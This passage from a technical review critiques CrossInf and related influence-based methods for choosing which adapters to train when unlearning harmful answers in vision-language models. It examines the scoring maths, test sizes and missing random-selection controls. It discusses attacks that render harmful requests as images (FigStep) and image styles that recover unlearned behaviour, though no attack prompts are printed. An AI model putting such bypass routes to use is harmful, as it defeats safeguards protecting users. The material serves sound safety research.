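| OpenBookQA | 0.09 |
| Science | −0.69 |
| Common sense | 0.12 |

The average is close to zero. On the science questions, layers that received many experts under one method tended to receive few under the other.

Askari and colleagues conclude that methods without curvature fail to capture how well each layer is trained. The correlations alone are not enough to support this conclusion, because they would look the same if DataInf were the inaccurate method. Deciding between the two explanations would require fine-tuning the model with TracIn's allocation as well and comparing the accuracies, but they do not report this comparison.

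Much of the disagreement may arise because TracIn ranks layers partly by gradient size. Making all of one layer's gradients ten times as large would make its TracIn score a hundred times as large but leave its DataInf score unchanged, because the damping adjusts. DataInf's behaviour is more sensible, since measuring a layer's weights in different units would change the size of its gradients but not its exact influence. DataInf's ranking may still be wrong, because the method makes other errors in comparing layers.

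LayerIF also produces a different allocation for each dataset. Askari and colleagues present this as evidence that layers specialise, but noise would produce different allocations too. One could check for this by randomly splitting a dataset in half and computing the scores on each half. If the two rankings differ as much as those of two unrelated datasets, the different allocations are not evidence of specialisation.

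### Whole layers or single matrices

Scoring smaller units can separate parts that do different jobs, but each score then comes from fewer weights and is usually noisier. Askari and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 70% of the weights removed, comparing a separate score for each matrix with the layer's average score applied to all its matrices. Accuracy was 2.14% better with the layer average across three pruning methods.

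Balaji and colleagues, by contrast, consider a whole layer too coarse a unit for CrossInf because it combines attention matrices, feed-forward matrices and, in IDEFICS, the gated cross-attention that brings in the image. WAGLE's results give this view some support, since the share of selected weights differed markedly between the query and value matrices of the same model.

The pruning result does not refute this choice, because the tasks differ. Pruning removes some weights from every matrix, and an inaccurate score can remove so many from one matrix that the whole layer is damaged. If a score is wrong when selecting parts to train, an adapter that should have been trained stays frozen, but its neighbours may make up for it. Noise is still a problem in both tasks. A Llama layer has seven large matrices, and if the errors in their scores were independent and of similar size, averaging the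 scores would reduce the error by a factor of about 2.6. Scoring each matrix separately loses this reduction.

Scoring each matrix separately also means comparing matrices of different sizes, a problem that does not arise when scoring whole layers of equal size. DataInf's damping depends on the average squared gradient per weight. If two matrices have gradients of the same overall length but one has twice as many weights, the larger one gets half the damping and can score up to twice as high. A ranking of single matrices may therefore favour the large feed-forward ones because of their size rather than what they have learned. Comparing each matrix only with others of its own type, such as query matrices with query matrices, would avoid this.

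## How components are scored against the other modality

LayerIF (Askari and colleagues) and WAGLE (Jia and colleagues) are designed for text-only models, so neither can identify the parts of a vision-language model that connect images with text. Balaji and colleagues try to identify these parts with CrossInf, which scores each adapter with examples from both modalities.

### From two sets of examples to a list of adapters

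CrossInf uses a forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$ of harmful examples and a small probe set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{cross}}$ from the other modality. If the harmful examples come with images, the probe examples are text, and the reverse holds if the harmful examples are text.

1. Attach a LoRA adapter to each chosen weight matrix of the language model. This gives one layer-module pair $b$ per adapter.
2. For every example in both sets, compute the gradient of the loss. For each pair, record only the lengths (norms) of the gradients with respect to A and B:

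$$x^{(b)} = \big(\|\nabla_A L\|,\; \|\nabla_B L\|\big)$$

3. Stack these pairs of numbers into two tables. $G_f^{(b)}$ has one row for each of the $n_f$ forget examples, and $G_{\text{cross}}^{(b)}$ has one row for each probe example.
4. Build a 2-by-2 matrix from the forget set, with damping $\lambda$:

$$C^{(b)} = \frac{1}{n_f}\, G_f^{(b)\top} G_f^{(b)} + \lambda I$$

5. Compute the influence matrix, which has a row for every probe example and a column for every forget example:

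$$\mathrm{IF}_b = -\,G_{\text{cross}}^{(b)}\,\big(C^{(b)}\big)^{-1} G_f^{(b)\top}$$

6. Add up the absolute values of its entries to get the score of the pair:

$$S^{(b)} = \sum_{i,j} \big|\mathrm{IF}_b[i,j]\big|$$

7. Rank the pairs by score, keep the top $k$% and freeze the rest.
8. Unlearn on the forget set, training only the adapters that remain.

$C^{(b)}$ replaces the damped Hessian. It is a 2-by-2 matrix and easy to invert exactly, so CrossInf doesn't need DataInf's shortcut of averaging many inverses. Balaji and colleagues still call the results DataInf scores.

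The last step uses the same three-part loss as ordinary unlearning. With $\mathcal{D}_r$ for the retain set and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ for fixed positive weights, it has the form

$$-\,w_1 \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_f} L(x,y) \;+\; w_2 \sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_f} L(x,\text{refusal}) \;+\; w_3 \sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_r} D\big(p_{\text{frozen}}(x),\, p_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the harmful answer, and $D$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the frozen copy. The probe set does not appear in this loss, so it affects the result only through the choice of adapters.

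Balaji and colleagues tried $k$ = 10, 30 and 50, and chose 50 for LLaVA and 30 for InstructBLIP and IDEFICS. A language model with 32 layers and adapters on all four attention matrices would have 128 pairs, so $k$ = 50 would keep 64 of them (50%) and $k$ = 30 would keep 38 (about 30%).

### Cost and data

Scoring used 100 forget examples and 50 probe examples. Each run used a single graphics processor.

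| Model | Scoring time | Share of training time |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 75.1 seconds | 3.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 98.2 seconds | 8.7% |
| IDEFICS | 107.7 seconds | 8.4% |

This is between 0.5 and 0.7 seconds per example. The scores don't depend on $k$, so one calculation is enough to try several values.

The method also needs little data in the second modality. The full forget sets contain 1,500 examples, and no probe example has to match any of them. *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues) offers some independent support for unlearning with one modality. It found that multimodal forget data brought no benefit over text alone and took much more computation. However, the paper tested whether unlearning in text protects against attacks that use images, and the result could differ in the other direction.

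A company that has 50 harmful text examples could also add them to its 1,500 image examples and unlearn from both. This is the natural baseline for CrossInf because it uses the same data. Comparing the two would show whether the probe examples are more useful for choosing adapters than for training them.

Anyone repeating the method should also keep the probe examples separate from the test. Balaji and colleagues' test of transfer from images to text has 72 prompts, so if 50 probe examples were drawn from it, the selection step would use most of the test.

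### What the two norms leave out

Kwon and colleagues compute DataInf from inner products of full gradients. An inner product multiplies two gradients entry by entry and sums the results, so it is positive when the gradients point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they are opposed. CrossInf uses only the lengths of the gradients, not their directions. Balaji and colleagues credit DataInf with both the two-number summary and the sum of absolute values, but DataInf uses neither and instead sums signed influences over the layers.

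A small example shows how much this matters. Take one forget example and one probe example, both with norms (3, 4), and set the damping to 1. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 3\cdot 3+1 & 3\cdot 4 \\ 3\cdot 4 & 4\cdot 4+1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 12 \\ 12 & 17 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this matrix by (3, 4) gives 26 times (3, 4), so its inverse divides (3, 4) by 26. The score is (3 × 3 + 4 × 4)/26 = 25/26, or about 0.96, regardless of the gradients' directions. The table compares this score with the same calculation on full gradients. It omits the minus sign at the front of the influence formula so that a positive number means agreement.

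| Directions of the two gradients | Full gradients | CrossInf's norms |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 25/26 | 25/26 |
| At right angles | 0 | 25/26 |
| Opposed | −25/26 | 25/26 |

CrossInf gives all three adapters the same score, although they have very different consequences for unlearning. Unlearning raises the loss on the forget example by moving the weights along its gradient. If the probe gradient points in the same direction, the loss on the probe example rises too, and the unlearning transfers. If the gradients are at right angles, a small step leaves the probe loss unchanged. If they are opposed, the probe loss falls, so training the adapter to suppress the harmful answer to an image would make the harmful answer in text more likely.

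Gradients at right angles are not rare. Two random directions in the space of an adapter's 262,144 trainable numbers typically have a cosine of about 1/512. Real gradients are not random, and harmful answers probably share enough wording across modalities for many gradients to agree somewhat. If they agreed equally well in every component, discarding their directions would not harm the ranking. But a method for finding components shared between modalities has to detect where agreement is stronger, and gradient norms contain no information about that.

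Other influence calculations sometimes do the opposite and ignore the size of the gradients. Bergson's *Influence Functions & Preconditioners*, the documentation of a software library, describes influence as a similarity search over gradients and mentions scaling them to unit length, which keeps only their direction.

Using full gradients would not by itself fix the problem of opposed gradients, because the sum of absolute values still counts −25/26 and 25/26 equally. Balaji and colleagues want the score to measure how strongly the modalities are linked, regardless of sign. This is reasonable for describing where images and text interact, but they also use the score to choose which adapters to train, and the sign matters for that choice. A simple alternative would be to add up only the entries that predict a rise in the probe loss during unlearning, similar to LayerIF's rule.

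### Large forget gradients lower the score

Now make the forget gradient ten times as long, with norms (30, 40), and leave the probe gradient at (3, 4). For one forget example $f$ and one probe example $p$ with the same balance between the two norms, the score is

$$S = \frac{p^\top f}{\lambda + \|f\|^2}$$

The score falls from 0.96 to 250/2,501, or about 0.10. Setting the damping in proportion to the average squared gradient, as Kwon and colleagues do, gives the same tenfold drop. So when damping is small, the score mostly measures the size of the probe gradients relative to the forget gradients.

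This happens because the forget set supplies both the gradients and the curvature. In the original influence formula, the Hessian describes the whole training set, and a single example hardly affects it. Making that example's gradient ten times as long therefore makes its influence about ten times as large. In CrossInf, a component where the forget examples have long gradients counts as steep, and the formula treats its weights as hard to move. But unlearning aims to raise the loss on these examples, so steepness on the forget set should help. The curvature should come from the data on which the model must keep its behaviour, but CrossInf's score does not use the retain set.

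When damping is negligible, dividing by the size of the forget gradients prevents a component from scoring higher just because all its gradients are larger. DataInf shares this advantage.

The advantage disappears if damping is large and identical for every component. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the forget and probe gradients have the same direction and length, the score is about 0.01 for a length of 0.1, 0.5 for a length of 1, and 0.99 for a length of 10. Components with short gradients drop out of the ranking even though the relation between the modalities is the same in all three cases. Repeating the ranking with several values of $\lambda$ would show whether the same adapters stay at the top.

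### Adapters before training

One of the two norms may always be zero. An adapter changes a frozen matrix $W_0$ to $W = W_0 + sBA$, where $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. The chain rule gives the gradients of its two parts:

$$\nabla_A L = s\,B^\top \nabla_W L, \qquad \nabla_B L = s\,\nabla_W L\,A^\top$$

*LoRA* (2021), which introduced the technique, initialises A with random numbers and B with zeros, so that the adapter has no effect until training begins. But while B is zero, the gradient for A is also zero, for every example and in every layer. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) proves this as a step towards its own method for scoring adapters. The review *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) links this zero gradient with slow early training.

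Starting with zeros in A instead would cause the same problem for B, whose gradient would then vanish. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would stay at zero and the adapter would never learn anything (*The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, 2024).

Balaji and colleagues compute their scores before training, with a software library called PEFT. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the library sets B to zero by default. Balaji and colleagues list the rank, scaling and dropout of their adapters and mention no special starting values. If they used the default, each example's gradient comes down to a single number, the norm for B. Writing $f_j$ for this number on forget example $j$ and $p_i$ for probe example $i$, and using a bar for an average, the whole procedure simplifies to

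$$S^{(b)} = n_f\, n_p\; \frac{\bar p\;\bar f}{\overline{f^2} + \lambda}$$

where $n_p$ is the number of probe examples. With negligible damping, the ranking is then simply the average probe norm divided by the average forget norm, with a deduction for components where the forget norms vary a lot. Two forget examples with norms 4 and 4 lead to no deduction, while norms of 1 and 7 have the same average but reduce the score by 36%. No example interacts with any other in this formula. One could compute the score from a few averages without ever forming an influence matrix.

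Both gradient norms would be available if the scoring came after some training, or if both matrices started with non-zero values, as in the variant PiSSA. Balaji and colleagues have released their scoring code, so readers can check which case applies. Even with both norms, the score would still lack the directions of the gradients.

The norm for B does contain information about the frozen model. Zhang and colleagues show that, averaged over the random starting values of A,

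$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_B L\|^2 = \frac{s^2 r}{3\,d_{\text{in}}}\,\|\nabla_W L\|^2$$

where $r$ is the rank and $d_{\text{in}}$ the number of inputs to the matrix. With Balaji and colleagues' rank of 32 and scaling of 0.5, the gradient for B is typically about 1/39 as long as the gradient for a 4,096 by 4,096 frozen matrix. Before training, then, the score reflects how sensitive the loss is to changes in the original matrix. The factor 1/39 applies equally to the forget and probe examples, so it cancels when damping is small. When damping is fixed and not small, it makes the damping count for more.

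### Whether gradient size is a useful guide

If damping brings gradient size back into the score, the ranking may depend more on the model than on the examples. Zhang and colleagues computed the expected squared gradient of B for every attention and feed-forward matrix in two text-only models with 8 billion parameters. In Qwen3-8B, one of the 252 matrices, a feed-forward matrix in layer 6, accounted for 14.7–18.2% of the total on one dataset. It ranked first on all four datasets and at every stage of training they checked. In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top matrix was of the same type but in layer 1.

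A ranking by size would put these matrices at the top whether the examples were about explosives or school mathematics. The attention matrices varied much less from layer to layer, and Balaji and colleagues say they put their adapters on the language model's attention matrices, so the effect may be weaker in CrossInf. A simple check would be to recalculate the scores with harmless images and text and see whether the ranking changes.

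Size can nevertheless be a good guide to where training works well. Zhang and colleagues trained a single adapter on the leading matrix, using 0.7% of the trainable parameters of ordinary LoRA. On LLaMA, this adapter averaged 61.8 over six general benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for ordinary LoRA.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result with the text-only model Qwen2.5-3B in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*. They trained it on five tasks in sequence and allowed only 10% of the numbers in the B matrices to change, choosing either those with the largest average gradients before training or a random selection. After the fifth task, the loss on the four earlier tasks had risen by an average of 0.449 with the gradient-based selection and 0.294 with the random one. The random selection did better in all seven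 repetitions, and in all four on a second model, Phi-2. Most of the difference came from the medical task, and a comparison of accuracy on two of the tasks was inconclusive.

The two results are compatible. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, training the parameters selected by gradient taught the model each new task better than training randomly selected ones, but the model then forgot more of that task when trained on later ones. Updating parameters with large gradients seems to be an efficient way to change a model, as Zhang and colleagues also found, but it may disturb more of what the model already does. Unlearning has to leave other behaviour intact, which is another reason to include the retain set in the score. Neither experiment involved images or unlearning, though, and Sun and colleagues selected individual parameters, whereas CrossInf selects whole adapters.

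Their experiment also shows how a comparison with random selection can be unfair. When B starts at zero, a gradient-based rule can choose only from B, while an unrestricted random rule chooses from both A and B, so the two rules also differ in which parameters they can select. CrossInf avoids this problem because it trains both matrices of every adapter it selects. A fair random baseline for CrossInf would still need the same number of adapters, preferably with the same mix of query, key, value and output matrices.

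### Full gradients at a similar cost

The low cost of CrossInf is a weak argument for reducing each gradient to two norms. With full gradients, $C^{(b)}$ would be 262,144 numbers wide, which looks prohibitive, but a standard matrix identity avoids building it:

$$G_{\text{cross}}\Big(\tfrac{1}{n_f}G_f^\top G_f + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} G_f^\top \;=\; G_{\text{cross}}\,G_f^\top\Big(\tfrac{1}{n_f}G_f\,G_f^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

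The matrix to invert on the right has one row and one column per forget example, so with 100 examples it is 100 by 100. The rest of the calculation is inner products between gradients, about 10,000 for each layer-module pair. A modern graphics processor could compute them for all 128 pairs in seconds at most.

The program already computes the full gradients to measure their norms, so the main extra requirement is memory. At four bytes per number, 150 gradients take 157 megabytes for one pair and about 20 gigabytes for 128 pairs, though processing a few layers at a time requires far less. If B starts at zero, the gradients for A need no storage, which halves these figures. The scores would then distinguish components where the two modalities agree from those where they conflict, with perhaps a few more minutes of computing.

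## What happened when only the selected components were unlearned

Balaji and colleagues tested whether even a crude score could pick out a useful set of adapters. They trained only the selected adapters in LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, then checked whether the refusals carried over from each modality to the other.

| | Unlearning from text | Unlearning from images |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 1,500 harmful text requests | 1,500 harmful requests with images |
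| Retain set | 617 general questions (TruthfulQA) | 1,500 questions about images (VQA-v2) |
| Test in the trained modality | 750 text requests | 1,000 requests with images |
| Test in the other modality | 500 images (FigStep) | 72 text prompts |

FigStep is a public collection of images that contain written requests. No existing collection suited the test with text prompts, so Balaji and colleagues wrote their own. Their prompts cover 12 harmful topics from the image forget set, each in six wordings from direct to indirect.

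The results include two attack success rates, and lower is better for both. The refusal-phrase rate is the share of answers that contain none of 28 expressions typical of a refusal, such as "I cannot". The classifier rate is the share of answers that Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter safety classifier, marks as unsafe.

### From text to images

Unlearning from text carried over to FigStep's images even when no components were selected. Each cell gives the refusal-phrase rate, then the classifier rate, in percent.

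| Model | Text, before | Text, after | Images, before | Images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 58.0 / 10.7 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 85.6 / 33.8 | 0.9 / 0.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 88.7 / 22.5 | 7.4 / 1.1 | 96.6 / 12.4 | 4.4 / 0.0 |
| IDEFICS | 87.5 / 32.8 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 92.6 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

CrossInf had almost no room for improvement here and did about as well as ordinary unlearning. The experiment is a poor test of side effects because the models answered only 3% to 10.5% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly before unlearning.

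Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) had already found strong transfer from text to image-text requests in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, the first version of their paper on textual unlearning. They unlearned from text alone and then attacked LLaVA-1.5 with two collections of requests that combine images and text. The classifier rate fell from 75.7% to 7.5% on one collection and from 37.5% to 1.8% on the other. Unlearning from image-text pairs reduced these rates only to 28.5% and 21.0%, and it took 14.7 hours instead of 2.2. Balaji and colleagues use the same loss weights, adapter rank and number of training steps as this earlier work.

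That comparison does not isolate the effect of modality, because the image-text forget set, FigStep, was also small and uniform in style. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the weaker result to its narrow coverage. Text unlearning left accuracy on questions about images at about 68%, but it lowered LLaVA-1.5's average score on harmless text questions, as rated by a model of human preferences, from 0.49 to 0.31.

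### From images to text

CrossInf could help in the two of the three models where ordinary unlearning from images left a gap. The table gives results for different values of $k$, the percentage of adapters that CrossInf keeps, so $k$ = 100 means no selection. For each model, the first two rows give the refusal-phrase rate and the classifier rate, and the third gives accuracy on questions about images.

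| | Before unlearning | $k$ = 100 | $k$ = 50 | $k$ = 30 | $k$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, requests with images | 64.1 / 51.1 | 0.3 / 2.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.9 / 0.0 | 20.8 / 0.8 |
| LLaVA, text prompts | 73.6 / 36.1 | 40.3 / 13.9 | 43.1 / 1.4 | 47.2 / 5.6 | 61.1 / 1.4 |
| LLaVA, accuracy | 75.9 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| InstructBLIP, requests with images | 90.1 / 26.9 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 0.8 / 0.0 | 3.1 / 0.1 |
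| InstructBLIP, text prompts | 95.2 / 15.3 | 3.1 / 2.8 | 7.0 / 0.0 | 5.9 / 0.0 | 17.2 / 0.0 |
| InstructBLIP, accuracy | 78.7 | 79.3 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| IDEFICS, requests with images | 76.5 / 28.5 | 0.0 / 7.9 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| IDEFICS, text prompts | 100.0 / 31.9 | 31.9 / 9.7 | 27.8 / 1.4 | 27.8 / 0.0 | 43.1 / 1.4 |
| IDEFICS, accuracy | 23.7 | 11.5 | 24.4 | 31.7 | 32.0 |

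At the adopted settings ($k$ = 50 for LLaVA and 30 for the others), unlearning only the selected components reduced the classifier rate on text prompts from 13.9% to 1.4% for LLaVA, from 9.7% to 0% for IDEFICS and from 2.8% to 0% for InstructBLIP. Balaji and colleagues base their main claim on these figures. The refusal-phrase rate changed little, rising from 40.3% to 43.1% for LLaVA and from 3.1% to 5.9% for InstructBLIP, and falling from 31.9% to 27.8% for IDEFICS.

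The classifier rate also dropped from 2.4%, 1.2% and 7.9% to zero in the trained modality. CrossInf chooses components for their effect on the other modality, so an equal improvement in both suggests that the cause may be more general.

Selection did not reduce accuracy on image questions by more than a point in any model. In IDEFICS it apparently prevented a large drop, since accuracy was 11.5% without selection and 31.7% with it. The 31.7% is oddly high, because the original model scored only 23.7% and the training loss rewards staying close to the original on harmless inputs.

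### Why the two measures disagree

Balaji and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the way LLaVA declines requests after unlearning. It often answers that it doesn't know, repeats the question or gives a circular reply. None of these answers contains a standard refusal phrase, so phrase matching counts them as successful attacks, while the classifier marks them as safe because their content is harmless. Ordinary unlearning produces the same pattern, so they conclude that the refusal-phrase rate misses these refusals and that CrossInf is not the cause.

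The sample answers support this explanation, but a model that responds to a harmful question by repeating it seven times may also have lost some of its general ability to answer text questions. A model that produced only nonsense would have a classifier rate of zero. The experiment could not detect such damage because both the retain set and the accuracy test in this direction consist of questions about images. Testing the models on harmless text questions would detect it.

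The classifier also misses many unsafe answers. Three annotators each rated 250 answers without knowing which model or stage of the experiment they came from, and all three rated a shared set of 175. Unlearning lowered the share they judged unsafe by 36 percentage points, so the overall effect of unlearning is real. The annotators agreed with 90% of the classifier's unsafe labels, but the classifier missed 49% of the answers they judged unsafe, and 74% of those produced after unlearning. Phrase matching missed 28% overall.

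Suppose nine of the 72 prompts produced unsafe answers, a rate of 12.5%. If the classifier misses each unsafe answer with a probability of 74%, independently of the others, it would miss all nine about 7% of the time. A classifier rate of 0% therefore does not rule out a true rate of 12.5%. The human ratings cannot settle this, because they compare answers from before and after unlearning and give no separate figures for CrossInf.

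In Chakraborty and colleagues' study, the automatic measures were wrong in the opposite direction. After unlearning from image-text pairs, LLaVA-1.5's refusal-phrase rate on text requests fell from 48.4% to 31.6%, and its classifier rate fell from 16.2% to 11.1%. Human raters, who judged a smaller sample, found a drop from 46.2% to 5.2%. Transfer from images to text was therefore weak by both automatic measures but strong by human judgement, so relying on either automatic measure alone would be unwise.

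### How much 72 prompts can show

The classifier rates correspond to very few answers because there were only 72 prompts. Selection reduced the number of answers marked unsafe from 10 to 1 for LLaVA, from 7 to 0 for IDEFICS and from 2 to 0 for InstructBLIP. If selection had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.01 for LLaVA, 0.01 for IDEFICS and 0.5 for InstructBLIP (Fisher's exact test).

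Even the two low probabilities overstate the evidence. The test treats the prompts as independent, but they come in groups of six on the same topic, and a model that answers one wording is more likely to answer another. Balaji and colleagues also compared three values of $k$ on the same prompts before choosing one for each model. If they had used $k$ = 30 for LLaVA, as they did for the other two models, the classifier would have marked 4 answers as unsafe instead of 1, and the probability would have been about 0.16.

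Comparing two of the experiments reveals a more serious problem. Both used ordinary unlearning of the language model with the same data, one as the baseline for CrossInf and the other in a comparison of different parts of the model. The table gives the refusal-phrase and classifier rates on text prompts.

| Model | No selection, first run | No selection, second run | CrossInf |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40.3 / 13.9 | 44.4 / 16.7 | 43.1 / 1.4 |
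| InstructBLIP | 3.1 / 2.8 | 2.8 / 2.8 | 5.9 / 0.0 |
| IDEFICS | 31.9 / 9.7 | 4.2 / 1.4 | 27.8 / 0.0 |

The second IDEFICS run, without any selection, had one answer marked unsafe, compared with none for CrossInf, and a far lower refusal-phrase rate. Its accuracy on image questions was 28.5%, compared with 11.5% in the first run. CrossInf's apparent safety and accuracy benefits for IDEFICS could therefore be ordinary variation between training runs. The improvement in LLaVA's classifier rate remains after this check and is the best evidence for the method.

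Several of InstructBLIP's reported refusal-phrase rates, including 3.1% and 17.2%, are also hard to reconcile with the set-up because they do not correspond to any whole number of prompts out of 72.

### Requests rendered as images

Balaji and colleagues also tested the text-unlearned models on 90 images of their own, which contain written requests in more varied styles than FigStep's. The table gives the two attack success rates, with the result for the adopted $k$ in bold.

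| Model | No selection | $k$ = 50 | $k$ = 30 | $k$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.2 / 16.3 | **62.5 / 0.0** | 47.1 / 0.0 | 76.0 / 1.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 57.7 / 19.2 | 42.9 / 0.0 | **63.5 / 0.0** | 13.5 / 0.0 |
| IDEFICS | 64.4 / 39.4 | 3.8 / 0.0 | **22.1 / 0.0** | 98.1 / 0.0 |

Without selection, the refusal-phrase rates were between 58% and 69%, although the same models had scored below 5% on FigStep. The strong transfer from text to images therefore depended partly on the style of the test images. Balaji and colleagues conclude that an attacker can recover most of the unlearned behaviour in this way. They may be right, but they give no rates for these images before unlearning, and nonsense responses count as successes in the refusal-phrase rate.

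For this test they highlight the value of $k$ with the lowest refusal-phrase rate for each model (30 for LLaVA, 10 for InstructBLIP and 50 for IDEFICS). None of these is the value they adopted for that model elsewhere. At the adopted values, only IDEFICS improves clearly. LLaVA improves slightly, from 69.2% to 62.5%, and InstructBLIP gets worse, from 57.7% to 63.5%. The results at the adopted values are the relevant ones, because a company has to choose $k$ before it knows which attacks it will face.

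The results also vary erratically with $k$. InstructBLIP's refusal-phrase rate goes from 13.5% to 63.5%, then 42.9%, then 57.7% as more adapters are trained. Balaji and colleagues suggest that beyond some point, less influential components dilute the effect of the others. Dilution could explain a single rise, but not the fall and second rise that follow. Variation between runs could explain all three changes.

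Every selection did well according to the classifier, including IDEFICS at $k$ = 10, where 98.1% of the answers contained no refusal. Those answers may have been harmless nonsense, or the classifier may have missed the harmful ones. The number of images is also uncertain, because all but one of the percentages in the table match whole numbers out of 104 rather than the stated 90 (69.2%, for instance, is 72 out of 104).

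### The missing control

Balaji and colleagues never trained a random set of adapters of the same size, or the lowest-scoring set, for comparison. Each CrossInf run trains fewer adapters than its comparison run, so its advantage could come from changing less of the model rather than from which adapters were chosen. LLaVA's results fit this explanation. On text prompts, as measured by the classifier, all three partial selections beat training every adapter, and training 10% of the adapters worked as well as training 50%. In the text-only WAGLE experiments, random selection often performed nearly as well as influence-based selection.

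Judging by the scoring times and their share of training time, one training run takes between 19 and 33 minutes, depending on the model. Running the control with ten random selections for each of the three models would therefore take only about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, plus testing time.

*Words Before Pixels* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested targeted selection against controls in a related experiment. Its method, ModRoute, selects training examples instead of components. It finds the examples whose loss is most sensitive to the image's pixels and replaces those images with written descriptions during unlearning. After converting the most sensitive half of the examples, LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.847 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness. Converting a random half gave 0.581, and converting the least sensitive half gave 0.664.

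These controls are much stronger evidence for ModRoute than any available for CrossInf, but they also show how a control can mislead. When Yao and colleagues converted a random three-quarters of the examples, the score was 0.826, nearly as good as ModRoute's best. Most of ModRoute's advantage disappears when both methods use their best settings. A fair test of CrossInf would therefore try random selections at every value of $k$.

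The same work bears on a simpler alternative, which is to add the probe examples to the forget set. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to judge how harmful Covid memes were, then made it unlearn some of them. After unlearning from 250 memes with their images, it still classified 81.0% of the forget set correctly. With 250 text versions, the figure was 71.4%. With 50 memes and 150 text versions, it fell to 22.7%, although accuracy on the retain set was also lower, at 68.8% compared with 77.8% for the 250 memes. A small mixed set can evidently make a model forget far more than a larger set of one kind, at least when the text describes the same sort of material as the images.

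### Training other parts of the model

In another experiment, Balaji and colleagues used images for unlearning and placed adapters in different parts of the model. The table gives the refusal-phrase and classifier rates on requests with images and on text prompts.

| Adapters in | LLaVA, images | LLaVA, text | InstructBLIP, images | InstructBLIP, text | IDEFICS, images | IDEFICS, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
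| None (before unlearning) | 64.1 / 51.1 | 73.6 / 36.1 | 90.1 / 26.9 | 95.2 / 15.3 | 76.5 / 28.5 | 100.0 / 31.9 |
| Image encoder | 59.9 / 45.7 | 73.6 / 36.1 | 26.9 / 17.5 | 96.1 / 16.7 | 50.8 / 23.9 | 100.0 / 31.9 |
| Fusion mechanism | 41.3 / 36.3 | 73.6 / 36.1 | 83.3 / 38.0 | 100.0 / 27.8 | 3.5 / 6.5 | 100.0 / 31.9 |
| Language model | 0.3 / 1.9 | 44.4 / 16.7 | 0.4 / 0.1 | 2.8 / 2.8 | 0.0 / 10.0 | 4.2 / 1.4 |
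| Fusion and language model | 0.1 / 2.1 | 26.4 / 11.1 | 88.5 / 42.0 | 91.7 / 31.9 | 0.0 / 4.5 | 36.1 / 18.1 |

Unlearning transferred to text only when the adapters included the language model. Balaji and colleagues infer that harmful behaviour is represented in the language model. The experiment cannot support that inference, because a prompt without an image does not pass through the image encoder or the projector. Training those parts could not have changed the answers to text prompts, and the rates for LLaVA and IDEFICS are identical to those before unlearning. InstructBLIP's rates changed slightly, perhaps because the program supplied a blank image. The practical advice is still sound, because changing how a model responds to text requires changing the language model.

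The fusion result for IDEFICS shows that training a component can change a model's behavior even when the component doesn't store the relevant knowledge. Training only the cross-attention layers reduced the refusal-phrase rate on requests with images from 76.5% to 3.5%, while the model answered text prompts exactly as before. This was effective at blocking harmful answers to images, but the language model could still produce harmful answers.

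Training the fusion mechanism along with the language model improved transfer in LLaVA but worsened it in IDEFICS. Balaji and colleagues say InstructBLIP's result was identical to that of training the language model alone, but in their figures unlearning failed even on requests with images, so something probably went wrong in that run.

They attribute the differences between the models to how each one fuses the two modalities. In their account, InstructBLIP's 32 query tokens tie the modalities closely together, LLaVA's projector leaves them separable, and IDEFICS spreads the connection over so many layers that ordinary unlearning uses it poorly. If so, CrossInf should help IDEFICS most and LLaVA least. But LLaVA gained the most as measured by the classifier, and ordinary unlearning transferred almost completely in the second IDEFICS run.

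Balaji and colleagues also measured how much unlearning changed the adapters in each layer. Text and image unlearning had similar profiles, with correlations ranging from 0.55 for LLaVA to 0.71 for IDEFICS, and the largest changes were in layers 24 to 31. They conclude that the location of the changes cannot explain why transfer is stronger in one direction. This is hard to reconcile with a method that works only by selecting where to make changes, although totals for whole layers could hide differences between matrices. They do not report which adapters CrossInf selected, so comparing the selection with these profiles would require running the code.

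### Which direction transfers better

Balaji and colleagues found stronger transfer from text to images than from images to text, but the tests in the two directions were very different. One used 500 images in a single style, and the other used 72 prompts that included indirect and academic questions, some of which a model could answer harmlessly.

*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions with matched tests and found the opposite asymmetry. Its benchmark, UNLINK-VL, covers facts about 250 well-known people, places and other entities. Each of the 11,906 forget questions comes in two versions, one that names the entity and one that shows a picture of it. The training passages also come in two versions, which state the same facts. The table gives the percentage of forget questions that Qwen3-VL-8B still answered correctly after unlearning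 with two of the four methods tested.

| | Text training, text test | Text training, image test | Image training, image test | Image training, text test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| NPO, all weights | 49.8 | 71.0 | 45.2 | 62.9 |
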